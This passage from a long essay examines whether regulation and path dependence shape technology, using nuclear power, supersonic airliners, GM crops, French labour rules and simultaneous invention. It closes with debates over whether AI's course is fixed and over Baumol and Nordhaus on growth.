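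France also tightened its safety rules after Three Mile Island. But its single state-owned utility ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer, so engineers could work out once how to meet a new requirement and then reuse the solution. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered plants with different designs. Many people in France opposed nuclear power, and one protester died in a clash with police at Creys-Malville in 1977, but they had fewer ways than American opponents to delay a plant through the courts or local government.

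Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave out interest and that the study ignores problems with the French data. Outsiders have also been unable to check most of the South Korean figures. These objections weaken the claim that other countries controlled costs, but French plants were still much cheaper than American ones.

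Government support has not prevented cost increases either. France began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid only in 2024, at about four times the original budget. The French industry had built few reactors at home since the 1990s and had lost much of its expertise. The Institute for Progress estimates that the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $8,000 per kilowatt before interest and nearly double that with interest.

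In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) found that costs in the seven countries he studied fell quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s. He estimated that nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much if the early trend had continued. This is probably far too optimistic, because the early trend covers few reactors, and American manufacturers sold some of them at a loss in the 1960s, which made them look cheaper than they were. Regulation and the way the United States applied it probably explain a large part of the rise in American costs, but much less of the early fall in orders.

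### Supersonic airliners

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge and reach the ground as a loud boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to protect people from the noise rather than to ban speed itself. But researchers could not say how loud a boom people would accept, so the agency prohibited all civil flight above Mach 1, the speed of sound.

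Congress had already ended the American supersonic programme in 1971 by cutting off funding for Boeing's design, after a campaign about noise, cost and damage to the atmosphere. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French airliner, in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued the ban. The airlines may have been anticipating the ban, which the agency had proposed in 1970.

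Ocean routes are a better test, because airlines could fly at full speed there. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Concorde also lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Britain and France built twenty aircraft, including prototypes, and only their national airlines bought any. British Airways later made an operating profit by charging very high fares between London and New York, but taxpayers had paid for the aircraft's development. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

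The Soviet Union allowed supersonic flights over land, and its Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata. The service ended in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. Permission to fly over land was not enough to keep it going, but the aircraft also had serious technical faults, so its failure is weak evidence of how a better one might have done.

The ban probably did more harm to Concorde's possible successors, because it closed some of the world's busiest routes to them. Airport noise was another obstacle. In 1978 the FAA exempted existing Concordes from new noise limits but said it would not approve any future supersonic aircraft that exceeded the noise limits for ordinary airliners. In 1990 it proposed a rule holding supersonic aircraft to the same take-off and landing noise limits as ordinary airliners, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research.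 For decades, investors had only the agency's stated policy, rather than a final rule, to tell them how quiet a new supersonic airliner would have to be.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. The deadline was 3 December 2025 (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026), but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. Comments closed on 17 August, and the rule was still pending on 25 August (DLA Piper, 2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill with a similar aim in March, which was waiting in the Senate at the end of June (Free Times, *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land*, 2026). The FAA still has to write noise standards for take-off and landing.

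The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the pressure of the boom at the ground is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's was about 1.9. One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour in warm air near the ground but only about 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. This difference bends the shock waves upwards, so they do not normally reach the ground if the aircraft flies at less than about 760 miles an hour, or Mach 1.15. The exact speed depends on the weather.

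At that speed, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would take about an hour and a quarter less than at today's 550 miles an hour. If airlines show little interest, that will not prove the old ban was harmless, because the new rule would still prevent overland flights at Concorde's speed unless designers can make the boom much quieter.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers use genetically modified (GM) varieties for more than 90% of their maize, soybeans and cotton. European farmers have grown only one GM crop on any scale, a maize called MON 810 that produces its own insecticide. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) describes how critics in the 1990s attacked GM products as "Frankenfoods", fearing allergies, antibiotic resistance, the spread of modified genes and corporate control over farmers.

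Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM products. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half did. Research declined too. A review for the European Commission by Lheureux and colleagues (2003) found that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998.

European shoppers did not want GM food, and supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s. But Europe imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly for animal feed and mostly GM. Meat and milk from animals fed GM soy do not need a GM label. So there is plenty of demand for GM products when they are cheap and the final customer does not see a label.

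Farmers' demand varies with the pests they face. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* reports that Czech farmers began growing MON 810 on small areas in 2005 but later gave it up because of the paperwork, although it was still legal. Spanish farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares in their peak years. The corn borer, the insect that MON 810 kills, does serious damage in north-eastern Spain, and Spain's own rules were less demanding. Paperwork seems to have been enough to stop the crop only where its benefits were modest.

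Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22%, increased farmers' profits by 68% and reduced pesticide use by 37%. Gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably gave up less than these averages suggest.

Buyers can also stop a product in countries where regulators have not banned it. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after North American growers warned that customers in Europe and Japan might refuse their harvest. Maize and soybeans had been easier to sell because they are mostly fed to animals.

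Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new EU law, Regulation 2026/1388, took effect on 16 July 2026, although most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028. It covers plants that breeders alter with newer techniques such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. Regulators will generally treat a plant like a conventional one if the changes are few enough and could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Other gene-edited plants will still need a GM-style safety assessment, and ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that member states may still ban their cultivation.

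The lighter rules exclude plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success in America. European breeders will therefore have more reason to work on other traits, such as resistance to drought and disease. Public opposition has kept most GM crops out of European fields for more than 25 years, but it has not stopped Europe from using a newer technique for some of the same purposes.

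### Other technologies that people chose not to pursue

Well-known controversies cannot show how common restraint is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. This work is called the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. By October 2023 the group had investigated the three cases below, which come from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

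| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
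| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards face blame for harming volunteers but not for delaying a vaccine |

These estimates are very rough. For geoengineering, most of the benefit would also go to people outside the country that paid for it, so that country's own incentive is much smaller than the total benefit. The restraint was also incomplete, since British researchers gave the COVID-19 virus to 36 volunteers in 2021, though too late to speed up the first vaccines.

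AI Impacts lists about a dozen other possible cases, including airships, fracking and human genetic engineering, but has not investigated them. It chose cases where restraint had occurred and did not count technologies that people adopted despite similar objections. The project therefore shows that societies sometimes give up very valuable technologies, but not how often.

### French labour rules and innovation

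Most regulation does not target a particular technology. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) measures the effect of French labour rules that apply to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, so hiring a fiftieth employee can be expensive.

The study covered 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all with between 10 and 100 employees at the start. The share of companies with patents rose with company size but dropped sharply just below 50 employees. To see whether the rules were responsible, the researchers examined how companies responded when demand grew in their foreign markets. Companies usually patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as they would if they were reluctant to grow.

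The researchers then estimated the cost to the whole economy. Above the threshold, patents increased with company size at only 0.949 times the rate below it. In their model, this ratio equals

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where τ is the tax on profits that would discourage innovation as much as the rules do, and η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it. With η at 1.5, the exponent is 2 and τ is about 2.6%. The model implies that a tax of this size reduces innovation by 5.7% and lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. After fifty years, the economy would be about 5% smaller than without the rules.

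The estimate is uncertain. Half of the simulated results fell between about 1% and 10%, and the loss was 9.2% with η set to 1.3 and 2.9% with η set to 2. It also depends on the assumption that the rules cause the difference between firms on either side of the threshold. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues finding no similar pattern in Britain or the United States, where regulation does not increase as much at 50 employees.

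The rules also affected the direction of innovation. They reduced patents for minor improvements but not for more radical inventions. A company that reaches the 50-employee threshold bears extra costs, so it has a reason to try only for inventions that would take it well past that size. Labour-saving inventions also became more common relative to others. Aghion and colleagues warn that they measured only the rules' costs, and that the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

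### Did regulation push invention into computing?

The investor Peter Thiel holds that computing advanced faster than other technologies because governments regulated "atoms" but left "bits" largely alone. In his essay *The End of the Future* (2011), he argued that progress had slowed in energy, transport and much of medicine, and that computers were the main exception. If regulation makes new reactors or aircraft unprofitable to build, talented engineers and their investors will go into software.

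The engineer J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He found that American energy use per person had grown for a long time and then levelled off in the 1970s. He also found that old predictions of technologies that needed little energy, such as pocket computers and video calls, had often come true, while predictions of those that needed a lot, such as flying cars, had not. Hall blamed regulation, lawsuits and a cultural hostility to energy use. For materials, he put more of the blame on established scientists, who he thought had diverted research money away from machines that build things atom by atom.

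Robert Gordon offers another explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics transformed daily life between about 1870 and 1970, and a society can make each of those changes only once. Gordon found that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. It then grew by 1.03% a year during the internet boom and 0.40% a year from 2004 to 2014.

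The United States created its main environmental and workplace safety agencies in 1970, and that timing fits Thiel and Hall's argument. But productivity growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, which had different rules, and computing costs had been falling rapidly since the 1940s, before the agencies existed. Bloom and his co-authors also found that research productivity fell in semiconductors, which shows that ideas can become much harder to find even in a lightly regulated field.

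The slowdown may also depend on how economists describe growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The growth rate therefore falls as productivity rises, since adding 1 to 50 is growth of 2% and adding 1 to 100 is growth of 1%. He finds only one change in the American trend in 130 years, an acceleration around 1930 after factories and homes had adopted electricity. If he is right, the trend did not change around 1970, so there is no change then for regulation to explain.

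Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) compared industries by counting restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and using software to estimate which industries each rule affected. They found that more heavily regulated industries had not seen a larger decline in the creation of new companies and jobs. This is evidence against the theory that regulation generally causes such declines, but the study did not measure invention, and one rule can do more damage than others containing thousands of restrictive words.

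Small aircraft are one of Hall's best examples. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed the cost of lawsuits. That year Congress stopped most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Deliveries roughly tripled by 2000, so the lawsuits had probably mattered. But deliveries were still only about a sixth of their peak, and expensive fuel, fewer new pilots and a large stock of used aircraft had also reduced demand.

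Solar panels and batteries are harder to fit into the division between bits and atoms, because both became much cheaper in the heavily regulated energy industry. But Gordon's account cannot explain why the same kind of reactor became so much more expensive in the United States than in France. His claim that the best inventions are behind us is also easier to make in hindsight. Thiel and Hall are persuasive about particular industries, especially nuclear power, but the evidence does not show that regulation caused the general slowdown or the success of computing.

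### When rules lead to more invention

A rule that makes pollution expensive gives companies a reason to look for ways to pollute less. In 2005 the European Union began requiring large power plants and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) used the law's size thresholds to measure its effect on patents. Fuel-burning plants, for instance, needed permits only if their capacity was above 20 megawatts, so the researchers could compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones.

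"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change" (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) estimates that the EU Emissions Trading System increased low-carbon patenting by regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. It increased low-carbon patenting in Europe as a whole by only nearly 1%, because most patents came from companies outside the scheme.

The form of a rule can matter as much as its strictness. David Popp (2003) studied the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke of American coal plants. Before 1990 the law effectively required new plants to install it, and inventors concentrated on making it cheaper to run. Under the permit system that Congress introduced in 1990, a plant that removed more sulphur needed fewer permits. Patenting fell after the change, but the new inventions removed more of the pollution.

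### When restraint has lasted

Bans seem to last longest when there are few producers and outsiders can easily detect violations. Only a few companies could build a supersonic airliner, for example, and thousands of people would have heard an illegal flight. The American ban also exempted military aircraft, so the armed forces had little reason to oppose it.

By contrast, Brazil failed to keep out GM soybeans. Courts blocked their cultivation in the late 1990s, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina, where it was legal. The ban was hard to enforce because the plants look like other soybeans and farmers can save seed from one harvest for the next. Thousands of growers broke it, and in 2003 the government gave in and legalised the crop, at first temporarily.

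An agreement between countries can stop production from moving abroad. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Industry also had substitutes to sell, which made the treaty much easier to comply with than a ban with no alternative. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned gases were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

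A technology is harder to restrain when it has military value, especially if work on it is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to discover it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to their 1963 agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect the fallout, but they continued to test underground.

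These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and weak demand may have made some of the bans easier to keep. The value of a technology can also change after countries give it up. Most European countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines when a large land war in Europe seemed unlikely. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they might need the mines again, and gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty.

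## Would the same inventions have come anyway?

A ban or an early accident has little lasting effect if someone else would soon have produced the same technology. According to the convergence argument, this is usually the case, because inventions appear once people have the knowledge and tools for them, whoever the inventor is. If that is right, path dependence can change details and cause delays, but it doesn't change where technology ends up.

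### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such multiple inventions, which had 148 cases according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently thought of running a railway on electricity. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

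By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. He thought social needs helped draw investigators to a problem, so his conditions include demand as well as technical opportunity.

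Merton also argued, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, that simultaneous discovery is the rule and that discoveries by one person are the exceptions that need explaining. Scientists usually drop a problem when they learn that someone else has solved it, so others may have been working towards a discovery that is credited to one person. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because even a discovery that nobody duplicated can count in its favour.

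### How often do inventors duplicate one another?

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) checks about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. Unlike a list of simultaneous inventions, the timeline includes inventions that nobody duplicated, so it can be used to estimate how common duplication is. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version, seriously attempted one or succeeded. In 72 cases, or 38% of the total, more than one succeeded or came close. These rates differed little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

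The larger count is generous. It includes the transistor because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs built one, although he almost certainly could not have made his with the materials of the time. It is also hard to establish that inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after examining a sample of Goodyear's.

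Duplication is much rarer in ordinary research, as the economist Matt Clancy found in his review of the evidence, *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects end this way. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. American patent officials had to decide who invented first for only about 0.02% of the successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. By a looser measure, based on applications rejected as not new, other inventors reinvented at most 8% of patented inventions within a decade.

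Clancy uses such rates to estimate what would happen if the original discoverer had given up. If someone else has a chance p of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Chance of discovery each year | Nobody after 20 years | Nobody after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the patent figure) | 85% | 67% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% |

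The formula assumes that the chance stays the same, although it may rise as neighbouring discoveries fill in the gaps or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. The chance also depends heavily on the discovery. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. The last row of the table is Clancy's example of an important problem that many people are working on. He concludes that someone would probably have made the central discoveries anyway, but might not have made the more specialised ones that branch off from them.

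This explains most of the gap between Potter's results and the others, since his sample contains only famous inventions. The sample probably also exaggerates the difference, because historians search for the forgotten rivals of famous inventors and rarely for those of obscure ones. Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people were looking for them. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, but he did not calculate a separate rate for them.

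### Rivals who read the same books

Inventors who never met may still have learned from the same people. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory of natural selection separately, but both drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population, as Kelly points out. In *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) says the concept of multiple discovery implies that scientists belong to a community and make discoveries through a continuing exchange of ideas. A simultaneous discovery therefore shows that the next step was likely given what the community already knew, but not that the community was bound to acquire that knowledge.

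The First World War provided a test by splitting the scientific community in two. After it began, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from enemy countries fell by 85%, and journals from the other side arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger that compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics grew less alike each year until the war ended. If the next step had been obvious to everyone, the two groups should have kept working on similar things.

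The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had already done extensive work on such problems. But the arrival of Soviet ideas did not greatly change the number of American papers or how often others cited them. Both sides may already have known the most important results, either because the results had crossed the border or because each side had found them independently.

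### Societies without contact

The Americas and Eurasia offer a better test, because their peoples developed separately for more than 10,000 years. People in both places domesticated crops, built cities and created states with taxes, nobles and standing armies. Writing appeared independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, emphasized these parallels in their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written". They concluded that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face the same problem end up with similar technology.

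The parallels are impressive because the Aztecs could not have copied Spain. But isolated societies still shared some influences. The last ice age ended for all of them at roughly the same time, and the warmer, steadier climate that followed probably made farming practical on several continents. Similar developments also came at different times, with states and writing appearing in Mesoamerica thousands of years later than in Mesopotamia.

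Some complex societies managed without writing. The Incas governed an empire of perhaps ten million people without writing in the usual sense, and kept their accounts on knotted cords. *No True Scotland*, an essay on innovation, gives the example of Cahokia, near modern St Louis, which became a complex and powerful hierarchical society without any writing system.

Wheeled transport is the best-known difference. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, but nobody there used carts. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago rejects the usual explanation that Mexico had no suitable animals to pull them. He notes that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. This is limited evidence of free choice, because people can overlook a useful design for a very long time without choosing to reject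 it. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they adopted the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages. Either way, knowing about the wheel was not enough to bring it into use for transport. Many archaeologists also think the wheeled vehicle spread across Eurasia from only one or two places, which would make it a poor example of independent invention.

### Competition between societies

Societies may also become alike because those that decline a powerful technology do not survive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than the reverse.

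Competition between societies works much like natural selection. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions, and those whose choices bring more wealth or military strength conquer or outproduce their rivals. The rivals either disappear or copy them. Nobody has to want this outcome. A society may prefer to live without factories, but that is hard when its neighbour uses factories to make guns.

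Japan could ignore most Western military technology for two centuries, but only while no foreign power came to threaten it. Its rulers restricted foreign trade and travel from the 1630s, and during a long peace they had little reason to improve their firearms. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Within fifty years the country had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy.

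Dafoe's main condition is scale. Over centuries and across continents, competition can leave societies with few options, while a historian who follows one invention for ten years will find plenty of room for politics, taste and luck. He therefore thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Competition must also be intense enough. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments promote new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of world politics affects how much pressure they feel. Drago similarly observes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never created bureaucratic states because they did not face the kind of competition that produced such states elsewhere.

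The technology must also make a significant difference to a country's wealth or power. Keyboard layouts have too little effect on either for competition between countries to remove a bad one. The same condition helps explain why some bans have lasted, since giving up supersonic airliners did not make a country easier to defeat.

### Is the course of AI already fixed?

The Mechanize founders apply both arguments to AI. They write that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future of civilisation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. They argue that companies will build AI that replaces workers entirely, because it will eventually be more useful than AI that assists them, and that any country that refuses it will fall far behind. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this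 or wait for others to do it.

Their evidence on timing is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Other inventions took much longer. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter says the science and technology behind the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. The short wait for GPT-4 therefore does not show that inventions normally follow soon after they become possible.

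The founders accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Drago replies that this narrows the claim from all technologies to those that offer a decisive advantage. The narrower claim is also impossible to refute if any technology that people gave up counts as not decisive. Nuclear weapons are a mixed case, because nine countries have them but others that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, have relied on American protection instead.

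Drago also argues that small groups changed the course of AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation funded by donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect the product to succeed. Drago thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer, and points out that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. That change shows that progress surprised the experts, but not how long other laboratories would have taken to do the same things. His examples are good evidence that a few people can change when a technology arrives by some years, and weaker evidence that they can change it by decades.

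The same invention can have different effects in different societies, so predicting that it will appear is not always enough to predict what it will do. The Chinese craftsman Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg. Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, so carving whole pages into wooden blocks often remained cheaper. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type soon greatly increased the supply of books.

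### Function, design and date

Much of this disagreement arises because people are asking about different things: a technology's function (what people use it for), its design (how it does this) or its date (when it becomes available). In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy makes a similar distinction. He expects policy and accident to greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major types would eventually appear in any version of history.

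He expects so much variety partly because new technologies often combine old ones. Fifty components can form more than a thousand trillion combinations, and inventors can try only a tiny fraction of them. But most combinations are useless, and inventors can discover the same laws of nature by many routes, so there may be far fewer useful functions than designs.

People would almost certainly have had electric light even if Thomas Edison had never been born. In the 1870s, gas lamps were dirty and sometimes dangerous, and electric arc lamps were too bright for a living room, so anyone who could light a room with electricity would have had a huge market. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by Kevin Kelly, cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Joseph Swan in England had a working bulb at almost the same time as Edison.

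The date was less certain. Swan experimented with strips of carbonised paper in the 1850s but gave up because his pumps left too much air in the bulb and the carbon soon burned away. He returned to much the same idea more than fifteen years later, in the 1870s, after the chemist Hermann Sprengel had invented a much better vacuum pump. If the pump had come a generation later, the practical bulb might have been delayed too, and gas companies would have had longer to improve their lamps.

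Inventors also had a real choice of design. Edison wanted to supply whole districts from one power station, so he gave his bulb a high-resistance filament. A 100-watt lamp of 100 ohms needs 100 volts and draws 1 amp, while a 100-watt lamp of 1 ohm needs 10 volts and draws 10 amps. The power lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the second lamp would waste 100 times as much power in the same cable. High resistance was therefore hard to avoid in a large network, but the exact voltage could vary. Edison's system ran at about 110 volts, and North American homes still use about 120. Berlin's electricity company began switching to 220 volts in 1899 to serve more customers through its existing cables, and most of Europe settled near that voltage.

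The likelihood of an invention depends on how broadly we describe it. Better indoor lighting was almost bound to appear, a glowing filament in a vacuum was likely, and a 110-volt network was one possibility among several. People can therefore always defend a claim of inevitability by making the description vaguer or the deadline later. To test such a claim, someone has to name the function and the date in advance.

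The convergence evidence partly supports and partly limits the account based on demand and path dependence. Simultaneous inventors were often pursuing the same buyers, as demand-pull predicts, and functions with few paying customers should attract fewer inventors. But when many people want a function and several designs can provide it, an early accident is unlikely to prevent it for good. In that case, path dependence mainly affects which design is adopted and when. Both can still matter a great deal, as the history of reactor designs suggests. A thirty-year delay in a cheap alternative to coal would mean thirty more years of pollution.

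Vinge's argument that several routes lead to greater-than-human intelligence is a claim about function, and the record of simultaneous invention gives it some support. Many wealthy companies and governments want more capable machines, so the result is unlikely to depend on any one laboratory. But lists of simultaneous inventions leave out functions that many people have pursued and nobody has yet achieved, such as commercial fusion power, which several countries have been working on since the 1950s. Simultaneous invention is also not evidence that the returns to research are high enough for runaway growth, because two teams can reach the same result in the same year whether their field is speeding up or slowing down.

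## Can fast progress in a few fields lift the whole economy?

Technologies improve at very different speeds, and a few fields, mainly in computing, have improved far faster than the rest for decades. Their effect on the economy depends on how well their products can replace the other things people buy and use.

### How fast do technologies improve?

Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee (2021) estimated yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technology domains, covering about 97% of American patents. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. Nobody has tracked performance in most domains, so the researchers relied on patent citations. Earlier work on 30 technologies with good records had shown that a field tends to improve faster when its patents are more central, meaning they lie on more of the citation chains linking older inventions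 to newer ones. The researchers applied that relationship to every domain.

Estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that treat hair and wrinkles to about 229% a year for certain systems that exchange information. Performance doubles in about 37 years at the lowest rate and in less than a year at the highest. The great majority of domains improve by less than 25% a year, and the fastest are concentrated in computing, software and communications. Most of these figures are predictions based on a pattern in 30 technologies, so the overall spread is more reliable than the rate for any one domain.

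Béla Nagy and co-authors (2013) used actual costs of 62 technologies, ranging from chemicals to electronics, to test which of six formulas best predicted later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every four years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs also fall by about 5% a year. The difference matters because a field without buyers will stall if production causes the improvement, but will still improve if time and general scientific progress cause it. The sample also probably favours successful technologies, because a product that few people buy rarely leaves a long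 record of costs.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen studied why the performing arts were always short of money. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in his day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baumol argued in 1967 that if people keep buying such services, more and more workers end up in industries where productivity grows slowly, and the whole economy's growth rate falls towards the rate in those industries.

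Nordhaus points out that the opposite can happen if buyers switch readily to whatever gets cheaper. Suppose people start by spending half their money on information, whose producers become 10% more productive each year, and half on handicrafts, whose producers improve by 1%. After about 54 years, the price of information relative to handicrafts is a hundredth of what it was. The table shows how people then divide their spending, for three elasticities of substitution between the two goods.

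| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share of spending | Growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1.8% a year |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% a year |
| 2 | 99% | 9.9% a year |

Consumption growth starts at 5.5% in every row. It then falls if the goods are complements and rises if they are substitutes. It can never exceed 10%, because it is an average of the two industries' growth rates, weighted by spending.

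Nordhaus tested this with American data on 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally lost a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below one. This shift has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories of information goods and services gained share as they became cheaper, but a separate statistical test of those six did not consistently show elastic demand.

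### Why only production can produce a singularity

Nordhaus's second mechanism works through production. The economy produces cheap "information capital", such as computers and software, and can then use it to produce more of the same. If this capital substitutes well enough for labour, output eventually becomes nearly proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity.

When firms reinvest a fixed share of output, the capital stock grows at a rate proportional to the productivity of capital. If that productivity rises by 10% a year, so does the growth rate, from 3% to 3.3%, then to 3.63%. It reaches 20% after 20 years and 52% after 30. This doesn't happen if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, because labour becomes the scarce input and takes a growing share of income.

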